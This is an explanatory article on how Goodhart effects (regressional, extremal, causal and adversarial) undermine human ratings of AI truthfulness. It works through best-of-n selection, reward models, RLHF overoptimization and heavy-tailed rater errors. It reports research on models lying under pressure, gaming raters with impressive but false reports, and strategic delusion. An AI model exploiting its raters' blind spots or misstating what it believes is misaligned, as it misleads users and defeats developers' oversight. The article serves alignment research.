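# Regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart effects on the truthfulness of AI models

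## What a model knows, what it reports and how people rate it

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a reliable guide once people use it as a target. It bears on the truthfulness of AI models because developers often train a language model (a program that has learned to write from a very large body of text), or choose among its answers, by how true people judge those answers to be, and people can misjudge. In *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that the law has at least four mechanisms, which he called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Each can weaken or destroy the link between a goal and the proxy that someone optimizes in its place. When a model is trained on people's judgments of what is true, those judgments are the proxy for truth.

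Human judgment is still a natural starting point for training truthful models. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) lists reinforcement learning on human evaluations of truth among the techniques that might make language models more truthful, whereas training on clicks might make them less so. It also warns that as models become more capable than the people rating them, a rater may be no better able to judge a model's claim than a hunter-gatherer would be to judge the statement that birds evolved from dinosaurs.

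### The drug trial

Suppose a company gives a heart drug to 2,000 patients and a placebo to 2,000 others. According to the paper's abstract, the drug cut "death or hospital admission" from 15% of patients to 12%. Tables later in the paper show that 80 patients died on the placebo and 81 on the drug, so the reduction was in admissions. Someone gives a language model the full paper and asks whether the trial shows that the drug saves lives. The true answer is no. A doctor with ten minutes and only the abstract then scores the model's answer from 0 to 10 by how likely she thinks it is to be true.

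The model's report is its answer, including any argument or evidence in it. The doctor is the rater, and her score is the rating. The model also has a belief about the trial, which can differ from the truth, from the report, or from both.

| What the model believes | What it reports | Is the report true? | Is it honest? | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug does not save lives | "No, it only reduces admissions" | Yes | Yes | 5 |
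| The drug does not save lives | "Yes, it saves lives" | No | No | 8 |
| The drug saves lives (it misread the tables) | "Yes, it saves lives" | No | Yes | 8 |
| The drug saves lives (it misread the tables) | "No, it only reduces admissions" | Yes | No | 5 |

A report is truthful if it is true, and honest if it matches what the model believes. The model that misread the tables and passed on its mistake gave a false report honestly. The same model would be dishonest if it gave the true report while believing it false, for instance because a rival company had instructed it to criticize the drug.

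The doctor gives both "yes" reports an 8 because she reads the same words each time, so nobody can tell from her rating whether the model was mistaken or knew better. Raters can also have trouble telling what a model did. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), nine raters read text in which a model promised to go through files one by one, but they could not reliably tell from the text alone whether it had done so or had opened the files in a batch.

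The remedy depends on why the model's answer was wrong. If the model misread the tables, it needs to read them better, and more candour won't help. If it read them correctly and said "yes" anyway, it has latent knowledge, which is information it holds and uses internally whether or not it reports it, and the remedy has to get the model to report that knowledge. So a rating can differ from the truth because the model didn't report what it knew, or because the model and the doctor were both mistaken.

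### What it takes to call a report honest

Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if everything it states is true, honest if it believes everything it states, and undeluded if everything it believes is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, because it states only what it believes and believes only what is true, but a system with only one of these two properties may state falsehoods.

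A single true report can be dishonest, as in the last line of the table. But Evans and colleagues consider a fully truthful system almost certain to be honest. This is plausible over many reports, because a model that contradicted its own beliefs could always report the truth only if those beliefs were wrong on exactly the points where it contradicted them. A model that never answers also counts as truthful and honest, so a developer has to want answers as well.

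Measuring honesty requires some way to find out what a model believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) inferred beliefs from the model's behaviour. Each of their 1,500 test items has a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%), and a prompt that pressures the model to misstate it. They separately asked the model the question three times in neutral terms, added two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions, and took consistent answers as its belief. They counted a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicted that belief, even if the statement was true.

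Among ten prominent models of early 2025, the share of test items on which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, accuracy of belief rose strongly with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Newer models have since replaced these, and prompts that press a model to lie differ from training on ratings. Still, the results show that knowledge and honesty can move in opposite directions, which a test of correct answers alone would miss.

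The method can miss dishonesty in rated models. If training had taught a model to give the popular answer whether or not it was asked neutrally, its neutral answers would match its answers under pressure, and the benchmark would score it as honest even if it held better information internally.

A model may often have no belief about the question it is answering. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) hypothesizes that when a commonly used model of that time got a general-knowledge question wrong, it had more likely made something up than learned a false belief. Under the definition in *Truthful AI*, such an answer is dishonest because the model asserts something it does not believe. Ren and colleagues do not count such cases as lies. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers lack insight into what a model takes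 to be true.

Rewarding and penalizing a model's reports can also change what it believes. If a developer rewards high ratings and penalizes reports that contradict the model's beliefs, training can satisfy both demands by making the model believe the well-rated falsehood. Evans and colleagues call this strategic delusion. The doctor would still give the false report an 8, the model would pass every test of honesty, and searching its internal states would not reveal the truth. This is one reason Evans and colleagues prefer standards of truthfulness to standards of honesty alone.

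### How ratings steer a model

The simplest method, called best-of-n, leaves the model unchanged. The developer draws n reports from the model on the same question, collects a rating for each and keeps the one with the highest rating. If the doctor rates four reports on the drug trial 5, 8, 6 and 3, the developer delivers the one rated 8, which in this example is a report that the drug saves lives.

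Nobody can pay doctors to score every draft, so developers usually train a reward model, a second model that predicts human ratings. They show raters two reports on the same question and record which one each rater prefers. Then they take a language model, alter it to put out a single number in place of text, and adjust it until preferred reports get the higher numbers. In the usual recipe, the difference between two scores fixes the predicted chance that a person prefers the first report:

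P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. The method needs a fair amount of data. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters. The smaller reward models they trained on its choices did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

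Once a reward model exists, the developer can use it to pick the best of n, or to change the language model itself by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop:

1. The language model writes reports in answer to a batch of questions.
2. The reward model scores each report.
3. The training program subtracts a penalty that grows as the language model drifts away from a frozen copy of its earlier self.
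4. An algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization, adjusts the language model's internal parameters so that reports with high net scores become more likely. The algorithm keeps each adjustment small.

The four steps then repeat with the altered model. After many rounds, the model produces on its first attempt the sort of report that the reward model scores highly. The truth about the trial and the model's beliefs about it influence this process only to the extent that they affect the score.

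Optimization strength means how far selection or training has moved the reports from those that the model would have given without it. Researchers commonly measure it by KL divergence, a number that is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they part. For best-of-n it has an exact formula, which Gao and colleagues use:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The divergence from the original model is about 0.6 for the best of 4 drafts, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000, the largest n tested. Its growth slows quickly as n increases because each extra draft still comes from the same unaltered model. In RLHF, every update builds on the one before, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. RLHF also diverged far more than best-of-n for comparable gains, so divergence is a fair measure of optimization strength within one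 method but not a good way to compare the two.

When a reward model is used, the proxy can diverge from the truth because the doctor misjudges the report or because the reward model mispredicts the doctor's judgment. Gao and colleagues studied only the second kind of error and name the first as the main limitation of their work. They illustrate the first with a robotic hand that, when trained from human feedback, learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends, among other things, testing the finished model against human judgments held back from training. Such a test would show if the reward model had mispredicted the doctor's judgment, but it would miss the doctor's own mistake if the people who supplied the held-back judgments had also seen only the abstract.

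### From monetary targets to four effects

Charles Goodhart, an economist then at the Bank of England, formulated his law for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. He proposed that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) keep the same wording in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*.

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. Central banks trying to control inflation had each picked the measure of the money supply with the most stable relation to national income, and had begun to use it to guide policy. By 1975 many of those relations had broken down, most conspicuously for the measures the banks had picked. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person encyclopedia entry reposted by a blog on central banking, describes the remark as "a humorous, throwaway line" based on limited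 observation and no deeper analysis. The more familiar version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, came in the 1990s. The entry credits it to Strathern in 1997, whereas Gao and colleagues trace it to Hoskin in 1996.

A throwaway line can cover several different things, and Garrabrant set out to separate them. His own examples come from height and basketball:

- Regressional: when people select on a proxy, they also select for the difference between the proxy and the goal, so a random seven-footer would probably play worse than the best player, who in his example stands 6′3″.
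- Extremal: cases in which the proxy takes an extreme value may be unlike the ordinary cases in which people observed the correlation, as with the tallest man on record, who at 8′11″ needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: when the proxy does not cause the goal, raising the proxy may leave the goal where it was, as for someone who takes up basketball in order to grow taller.
- Adversarial: optimizing a proxy gives others a reason to tie their own goals to it, and so aspiring professionals may lie about their height.

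Garrabrant regards the adversarial effect as the main mechanism behind the original law. Goodhart's later work with Hennessy is consistent with this view. In their model, a statistician publishes a formula for predicting people's outcomes, and those people then manipulate their own data, at some cost, to improve their predicted outcomes.

### The developer, the rater and the model

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the taxonomy using a common set of roles. A regulator wants a state of affairs that scores well on a goal, but doesn't know enough to act on the goal directly, so it acts on a metric. In the simplest version, the regulator sets a threshold and permits only states whose metric reaches it.

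For rated reports, the regulator is the developer, the states are the reports that a model might give, the goal is truth and the metric is the rating. A developer who delivers only reports that score 7 or more applies the threshold rule as written. On the drug trial, that developer would deliver "yes" and withhold "no".

In this scheme, the doctor is part of the metric, as a thermometer is part of a temperature reading. Giving her more time or the full paper changes the metric but not the goal or the states.

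The last role is the agent, a party whose goals differ from the regulator's. Only the adversarial effect involves an agent. When people rate a model's reports, the agent is the model. This fit is slightly awkward because the agent in the standard examples is outside the system, like the people in a perhaps legendary story from colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Here the model both supplies the states and might game the metric, and the developer's training helps shape whatever goals it has. The other three effects can occur even if the model has no goals.

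Manheim and Garrabrant also distinguish selecting among states of the world from intervening on them. Regressional and extremal effects need only selection, in which the regulator keeps the states with a high metric without changing them. A causal effect needs an intervention, which changes the states or how they come about. In their example, a planner uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills, but building enough of them in one area changes the wind.

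In the drug trial, suppose that reports quoting figures from the paper's tables are true more often than reports quoting none, because a model that has found the right table usually answers correctly. Suppose also that the doctor likes figures. If the developer draws sixteen reports and keeps the one the doctor rates highest, it will probably contain figures and be somewhat more likely to be true for that reason. If the developer instead instructs the model to put figures into every report, the ratings will rise just the same, but the figures will no longer indicate much, because they will appear whether or not the model has found the right table. Garrabrant uses this contrast as a test for a causal effect, which disappears if one samples cases that already have a high proxy value instead of intervening to raise it.

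Best-of-n is a form of selection, but RLHF is harder to classify. One can describe it as selection, a search through possible models that keeps whichever score well, and Garrabrant observes that choosing an algorithm by its test results does not change how the algorithm performs. However, each round of RLHF also changes the process that produces the reports and can strengthen any habit that raises ratings, including quoting figures, so one can also describe it as intervention. The second description seems closer to the procedure, though the classification depends on whether one counts reports or whole models as the states.

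The obvious remedy for bad ratings is a better rater. Some of the four effects should shrink if the doctor has the whole paper and a free afternoon to read it, though this leaves open which ones and by how much. Optimization strength also matters. Keeping the highest-rated of 4 reports may cause only mild problems, while keeping the highest-rated of 60,000, or running RLHF for a long time, may produce effects that were absent before. Some failures may also require a model that predicts its rater, so that its report depends on what this doctor will accept given this abstract.

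## Regressional effects, where selection picks up the rater's random errors

An unbiased rater can still produce a regressional effect. Suppose the doctor from the drug trial rates some reports too high and others too low by chance, because she skims a paragraph or misremembers a term. Her errors average zero over many reports. But if a developer keeps only her highest-rated report, her rating of that report will be too high on average, because a report is more likely to come top if she erred in its favour.

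### The additive noise model

Manheim and Garrabrant write the simplest version as M = G + noise, where M is the metric and G the goal. For rated reports this becomes:

rating = truth score + noise

The truth score represents how true a report is, which is a matter of degree because a report usually makes several claims. The model's average draft scores 0, and the ratings use this same scale instead of the doctor's 0 to 10. The truth score and the noise are independent and normally distributed, and the noise averages zero.

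The formula for the expected truth score of a report with rating r takes four steps:

1. The variance of the ratings is Var(truth) + Var(noise), because the two parts are independent.
2. The covariance between rating and truth score is Var(truth), because the noise adds nothing to it.
3. The best straight-line prediction of the truth score from the rating has a slope equal to that covariance divided by the variance of the ratings.
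4. When both parts are normal, the straight-line prediction is also the exact average truth score at each rating.

expected truth score = r × Var(truth) / (Var(truth) + Var(noise))

Gao and colleagues give the same formula for any averages and show that it also holds approximately when the noise is small and bounded. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so a report rated 2 has an expected truth score of 1 and an expected random error of 1.

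Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Pupils with the best marks on one test tend to do worse on the next, because some of them were lucky the first time.

The top-rated report is still the best one to keep. Every rating shrinks by the same fraction, so a higher rating means a higher expected truth score. For this reason, *Goodhart Taxonomy* calls the regressional effect by far the most benign of the four, though also the hardest to avoid.

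This advice depends on every report having the same noise variance. Suppose the doctor rates a long technical report 2.5 and a short plain one 2.0, and her noise variance is 3 on technical reports and 1 on plain ones. With a truth variance of 1, the expected truth scores are 2.5 × 1/4 ≈ 0.63 and 2.0 × 1/2 = 1.0, so the developer should keep the plain report despite its lower rating.

### The optimizer's curse

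Decision analysts met the same problem when they compared projects by estimated value. Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. The online entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest case, in which three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest of the three estimates is 0.85 too high.

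The disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, because luck then matters less to which option wins. According to Smith and Winkler's corrected figures (2007), a gap of 1 between the true values reduces the expected disappointment to 0.54, and the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. At a gap of 3, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. Best-of-n is probably towards the small-gap end of this range, since the drafts all come from one model answering one question and may differ little in how true they are.

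Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates by Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". In the additive model, this means multiplying each rating by the fraction derived above. If the ratings are equally noisy for every report, the adjustment gives the developer an accurate expectation of how true the winner is, but it doesn't change which report wins.

A developer who does not know the variances can use a second rating instead. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends optimizing one proxy and estimating the result with another whose errors are independent of the first's. For example, a second doctor who had no part in the selection could rate only the winner, and on average her rating would equal its truth score.

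### Best of 16, worked through

Let the truth scores have variance 1 and the doctor's noise variance 1, and let the developer keep the highest-rated of sixteen independent drafts.

1. The ratings have variance 1 + 1 = 2, and so a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.414.
2. The largest of sixteen independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean.
3. The winner's expected rating is therefore 1.766 × 1.414 ≈ 2.50.
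4. Its expected truth score is 2.50 × 1/(1 + 1) ≈ 1.25.

A draft picked at random would have an expected truth score of 0, and a rater who made no errors would pick a draft that scored 1.77 on average. Selecting by the doctor's noisy ratings therefore achieves about 71% of the possible improvement, but her rating of the chosen draft is, on average, twice its truth score.

If four doctors with independent errors rate every draft and the developer averages their ratings, the noise variance falls to 1/4. The averaged ratings then have a variance of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1.118. The winner's expected rating is 1.766 × 1.118 ≈ 1.97, and its expected truth score is 1.97 × 1/1.25 ≈ 1.58.

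Doctors who have read the same abstract will probably share some of their errors. Suppose half of each doctor's noise variance comes from errors that all four make on the same draft. Averaging does not reduce that half and divides the rest by four, so the noise variance of the average is 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625. The averaged ratings have a variance of 1.625 and a standard deviation of 1.275, so the winner's expected rating is 1.766 × 1.275 ≈ 2.25. The winner's expected truth score is 2.25 × 1/1.625 ≈ 1.39.

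| Who rates the sixteen drafts | Noise variance | Winner's expected rating | Winner's expected truth score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One doctor | 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Four doctors, half the noise variance shared | 0.625 | 2.25 | 1.39 |
| Four doctors, independent errors | 0.25 | 1.97 | 1.58 |
| A rater who makes no errors | 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

With half the noise variance shared, even an unlimited number of doctors would raise the expected truth score only to about 1.44. Shared errors also make raters look more reliable than they are. The ratings of two doctors with independent errors have a correlation of 0.5, compared with 0.75 for two who share half their noise variance, so a developer who took agreement as a sign of quality would hire the worse pair. Shared errors also inflate a second doctor's rating of the winner. If she shares half her noise variance with the doctor who picked it, she will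 rate it about 1.87 on average, although its expected truth score is 1.25.

More selection still helps in this model. Four doctors rating sixteen drafts produce 64 ratings. If one doctor instead rated 64 drafts once each, the winner's expected truth score would be about 1.66, compared with 1.58 with four independent doctors, though its rating would be more inflated, at about 3.31. Random error of this kind is therefore no reason for a developer to select less strongly. Gao and colleagues found in their experiments that true scores eventually fell as optimization continued, which they attribute mainly to extremal effects.

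But the ratings become less informative near the top. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, observes that a metric's correlation with its goal inevitably weakens among cases chosen for scoring high on that metric. In the one-doctor example, rating and truth score correlate at 0.71 across all drafts but at only about 0.36 among the top-rated sixteenth. Once a developer has discarded the weaker drafts, the same doctor's ratings are much less useful for ranking the rest.

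### Errors a model can learn and errors it cannot

An error that all four doctors make on the same draft presumably has a shared cause, such as a phrase in the report or a gap in the abstract. A model might learn to produce whatever causes the error, but it could not learn to exploit a doctor's momentary lapse, because nothing in the report indicates when she will have one.

Suppose the doctor's random errors have a standard deviation of 1 and she also adds half a point to any report that contains figures. Over 1,000 reports with figures, her random errors will typically average within about 0.03 of zero, but the half point will remain. Training on her ratings would therefore push a model towards figures, but not consistently towards anything her random errors happened to favour. Best-of-n gives less protection against random errors because the developer chooses after the ratings are in,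 when an error that raises a report's rating affects the choice as much as a habitual preference of the same size.

A reward model fitted to the ratings can learn a rater's random errors as if they were consistent preferences. Suppose the phrase "hazard ratio" appears in only three of the training comparisons, each time in just one of the two reports, and the doctor was equally likely to choose either report. The chance that she chose the report with the phrase all three times is one in eight. If she did, the reward model may learn to score reports higher for containing it. With thousands of rare phrases in the data, many will have been favoured by chance.

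The doctor might choose differently if she saw the same pairs again, but the trained reward model gives the same report the same score every time. Averaging repeated scores therefore doesn't reduce its error, and because the error is predictable, RLHF can teach the language model to exploit it.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same starting model, randomly reversing a different share of the preferences in each one's training data. They treated each reward model in turn as the standard of truth and the other nine as flawed stand-ins for it. They then optimized a language model against each reward model, using both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning without a penalty for drifting from the original language model.

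Stand-in reward models that agreed more often with the standard generally gave better results, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. But stand-ins with similar accuracy could give quite different results. Wen and colleagues derived how accuracy should relate to the loss if the effect were purely regressional with normally distributed noise, and the stand-ins did not follow that relation closely. This is probably because the reversed preferences left each stand-in with mistakes in different places, and the optimized language model ran into some of them and not others.

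Gao and colleagues considered a developer who periodically retrains the reward model on new ratings. Under some simplifying assumptions, their fitted curves imply that this reduces the loss from strong optimization but leaves the regressional part unchanged. This makes sense if each new reward model has new random errors of about the same size.

### Good correlation, poor choices

Developers often check an AI judge by correlating its scores with trusted ones over a large set of answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, March 2026) tested whether a judge that passes this check also picks good answers. The study used 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and four answers to each question, generated by versions of Meta's Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared those scores with reference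 scores included in the data, and worked out how good an answer a developer would get by keeping the one GPT-5 scored highest.

Across all answers, the correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores was 0.47, which many developers would accept. But picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest gave only 21.0% of the improvement over a random pick that perfect selection would have given. That answer was the best one 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

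The overall correlation was misleading because most of the variation in scores was between questions (74% for GPT-5 and 81% for the reference). Some questions got worse answers from every model, and GPT-5's scores reflected this. But best-of-n compares only answers to the same question, and the correlation among those was just 0.27. Similarly, a doctor might know that the model is usually right about heart drugs and usually wrong about diets. Her ratings would correlate well with the truth over a mixed set of reports, but she might be no help in choosing among sixteen drafts about one drug trial.

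Under the additive model with normal noise, the share of the possible improvement that best-of-n captures equals the correlation within a question. In the worked example, the noisy doctor's correlation was 0.71 and she captured 71%. By the same rule, GPT-5 should have captured 27%. Landesberg attributes the shortfall partly to ties. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same question tied 67% of the time and the choice was often random.

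Forcing GPT-5 to compare two answers directly, instead of scoring each separately, raised the captured share from 21.1% to 61.2% in a test on 7,000 pairs. However, 500 of those pairs were easy because they included a deliberately unhelpful answer. In a small test with four answers per question, direct comparison did worse than scoring. Averaging five scores from the same judge raised its accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4% on 500 questions. This is consistent with the scores sharing errors, because averaging removes only errors that vary from one scoring to the next.

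The reference scores measure general quality, so this part of the study is only indirect evidence about truth. Landesberg also used 512 mathematics problems with answers marked right or wrong. On these, the overall correlation was 0.38, the correlation within a problem was 0.30 and the captured share was 30%. Landesberg also compared five judges on 500 of the Chatbot Arena questions. The captured share ranged from 18.6% for Llama 3.3 70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2, and it rose with the correlation within a question.

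Correlation is therefore a poor measure of a rater unless the developer calculates it on the choices the rater will face. Adding the deliberately unhelpful answers to the main test raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at telling similar answers apart. Landesberg also proves that a given overall correlation can occur with any captured share, from none to all. For a developer who wants true reports, the useful test is whether the rater prefers the true one among several drafts on the same question.

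### Whether the model knew better

Suppose the model has read the trial correctly and answers "no, the drug does not save lives" in 95% of its drafts, but "yes" in the rest because it draws its words partly at random. Among sixteen drafts, the chance of at least one "yes" is 1 − 0.95^16, or about 56%. If the doctor misreads that draft and rates it highest, the developer delivers a false report that contradicts what the model believes. The report counts as dishonest by the definition used for the drug trial, although the model did not aim to mislead anyone. The developer could find evidence of the model's belief in the discarded drafts, nearly all of which answer "no".

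Random error alone cannot make such reports more common than they were before selection. If the doctor's ratings were pure noise, each draft would have an equal chance of being selected, and the developer would deliver a "yes" 5% of the time, as often as the model writes one. If the doctor rates true reports one point higher on average, with a noise variance of 1, the rate falls to about 0.6%. So if a developer finds that selection has made false answers more frequent, the doctor must be rating false reports higher for some reason other than chance.

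## Extremal effects, where strong optimization reaches reports that raters judge badly

A doctor can rate ordinary reports accurately and still misjudge unusual ones. If some of those unusual reports get very high ratings, a developer who selects strongly enough for high ratings will find them. Manheim and Garrabrant call this an extremal effect, in which selection moves into a region where the relationship between the metric and the goal no longer holds. They distinguish two forms, model insufficiency and change in regime.

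### Where the rater's judgment gives out

In model insufficiency, people rely on a simplified relationship that is roughly right for the cases they have seen. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to fitting too simple a curve to data. The terms missing from the curve are small in the observed range but large in the cases that selection moves towards.

A rater's rule of thumb is this kind of simplification. Suppose the doctor from the drug trial trusts fluent reports with many citations. This works for ordinary reports, because a model that has found the relevant papers can cite them and usually answers correctly. The rule ignores whether the cited papers support the claim, which hardly matters in a typical draft with three citations. But the highest-rated of 10,000 drafts might get a 10 from the doctor by citing thirty papers as proof that this drug saves lives, when most of them are real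 papers about other drugs.

In a change of regime, the relationship itself changes beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance. For the doctor, the limit might be the statistics she can follow. She can use a table to check a report that 81 patients died on the drug and 80 on the placebo. Another report might claim that the drug does save lives once the patients who left the trial early are reweighted by a method she never learned. She cannot check this, so she rates it by how expert it sounds.

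A developer could find the gap in the citation rule by checking more ordinary reports, since a few of them will already cite papers that don't fit. But the developer couldn't learn how the doctor rates reports she can't follow by checking more reports that she can.

### One report in a thousand

A small change to the example with one doctor and purely random errors produces an extremal effect. Truth scores and random errors again have a variance of 1, so ratings and truth correlate at 0.71. But one draft in 1,000 is now a false report with a truth score of −3, which the doctor rates 7. That is about five standard deviations above her average rating, and higher than her rating of practically any ordinary draft.

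The chance that n drafts include at least one such report is 1 − 0.999^n, and if one is there, best-of-n delivers it.

| Drafts (n) | Chance of delivering the false report | Winner's expected rating | Winner's expected truth score | The same with random errors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.88 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 6.11 | −1.05 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 7.00 | −3.00 | 2.72 |

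If the only errors are random, the gap between rating and truth grows with n, but the truth score keeps rising. When the rare false report is included, the truth score peaks at about 1.37 near n = 60 and then falls. By 600 drafts, the developer would do better to pick a draft at random than to rely on the doctor, even though her ratings of the winners are still rising.

The usual check on a rater would not reveal the problem, because adding the rare report lowers the overall correlation between rating and truth only from 0.71 to 0.68. If the developer verified 500 random drafts, there would be a 61% chance that none of them was the rare false report.

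A truth score can also stop rising even when there is no special false report. *Goodhart Taxonomy* describes a proxy and a goal that are correlated and normally distributed, except that points outside a large circle are impossible. At first, drawing more points and keeping the one with the highest proxy value also tends to raise the goal. After enough draws, the point kept lies near the edge of the circle where the proxy is highest, and the goal there is only average. A page limit could have a similar effect on reports, because a report filled with whatever impresses the doctor has no room for the trial's results.

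### How far optimization moves the reports

To calculate KL divergence, one takes the logarithm of each report's new probability divided by its old one, and then averages over the reports that the optimized system gives. The formula for best-of-n given earlier follows in four steps:

1. Suppose a report gets a higher rating than a share u of the model's drafts. It wins if the other n − 1 drafts all rate lower, which has probability u^(n−1). Since it could be any of the n drafts, best-of-n delivers it n × u^(n−1) times as often as the model writes it.
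2. The logarithm of that ratio is ln n + (n − 1) × ln u.
3. Among winning reports, ln u averages −1/n.
4. The divergence is therefore ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This is exact if no two drafts tie, and otherwise it is an upper limit. The divergences for the table's four rows are 1.4, 3.6, 5.9 and 8.2.

Step 1 also shows that best-of-n can make a report at most n times as likely as it was under the original model. Wahi (2026) similarly points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that whether best-of-n finds a rare flaw depends on how often the original model produces it and on the number of draws. If the model writes the false report once in a million drafts, best-of-1,000 returns it about 0.1% of the time.

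Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling. If training makes the model give the one-in-1,000 report half the time and leaves it otherwise the same, the divergence is about 2.8. Best-of-44 has about the same divergence but gives the false report only 4% of the time. Two systems can therefore be equally far from the original model while one is much more exposed to the doctor's mistake. Wahi argues for this reason that distance alone cannot show how vulnerable a method is, since a small change may concentrate on a flaw close to the starting point and a large one may move the model toward reports that are rated accurately.

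### The curves of 2022 and what they measured

Gao and colleagues were the first to fit curves to this rise and fall. The large reward model that stood in for human raters, which they call the "gold" model, had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The smaller ones, against which they optimized a language model, had between 3 million and 3 billion. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score followed

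best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. They chose the best-of-n curve using results up to n = 1,000, and then it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the score would peak at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and return to zero at d = 5. In reinforcement learning, the logarithm makes the decline more gradual.

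Gao and colleagues compared these results with the four-way taxonomy. The reward model's own score rose roughly in proportion to d, and faster than α alone would give, a difference they attributed to the regressional effect. They blamed the downturn on extremal effects, which appear mostly in the β term, as optimized answers become unlike those the reward model learned from. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, which fits this reading if larger models judge unfamiliar answers better. A causal effect would have looked like a regressional one in their data. They expected no adversarial effects because their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model, and warned that the curves might not hold for models capable of doing so.

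In these curves, the score that a larger reward model gives a language model's outputs falls, but nobody checked whether the outputs it scored higher were true.

The downturn also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons. When GPT-4's preferences were used as the standard, the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the tendency of these methods to favour long answers did not prevent the downturn and may have made it worse, so removing one known bias from a proxy may not be enough.

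### Why the largest errors matter most

The rare false report was so harmful because the doctor misjudged it by so much. More generally, the outcome of strong selection depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Their probability falls at least exponentially with size in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, and more slowly in a heavy-tailed one. If the chance of an error above t points is 1/t³, an error above 100 points occurs in one report in a million. A normal error with a standard deviation of 1 would practically never be that large.

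El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out what happens as selection becomes stricter, assuming at first that the metric's errors are independent of the goal. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless and strong when it is harmful. With normally distributed errors, the correlation between metric and goal among the top cases fades extremely slowly. If the goal can only range from 0 to 1 and the errors are exponential, the goal improves and then levels off. With power-law errors, which are heavy-tailed, the goal improves, then falls sharply and ends up where it would have been without selection.

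Power-law errors cause the harm because those above a high threshold exceed it, on average, by an amount proportional to the threshold. A false report needs a larger error than a true one to reach a rating of 9, so among reports rated above 9, the false ones have higher ratings on average.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on selection from this. With power-law errors and a correlation of 0.99 between metric and goal, keeping fewer than the top 14% of cases can be counterproductive. Safely keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. Their corresponding rule for normal errors would allow selection down to about one case in 50 billion at a correlation of 0.99. A developer who knows only the correlation therefore has very little idea how far it is safe to select.

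Heavy-tailed errors can also defeat the usual safeguard in RLHF, which is to penalize KL divergence from the original model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that under such errors a model can reach any average reward it likes with almost no divergence and no improvement in the true goal. The example with probability 1/t³ shows why:

- Training makes reports with errors above 100 points occur once in 100 instead of once in a million. The average rating rises by about a point or more, at a divergence of about 0.08.
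- Training makes reports with errors above 10,000 points occur once in 10,000 instead of once in a trillion. The average rating again rises by about a point or more, but the divergence is only about 0.002.

If errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, making errors above 100 points occur 1% of the time would require a divergence of about 50. Kwa and colleagues show that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true goal, and the goal has no upper bound, relaxing the penalty improves the true outcome without limit.

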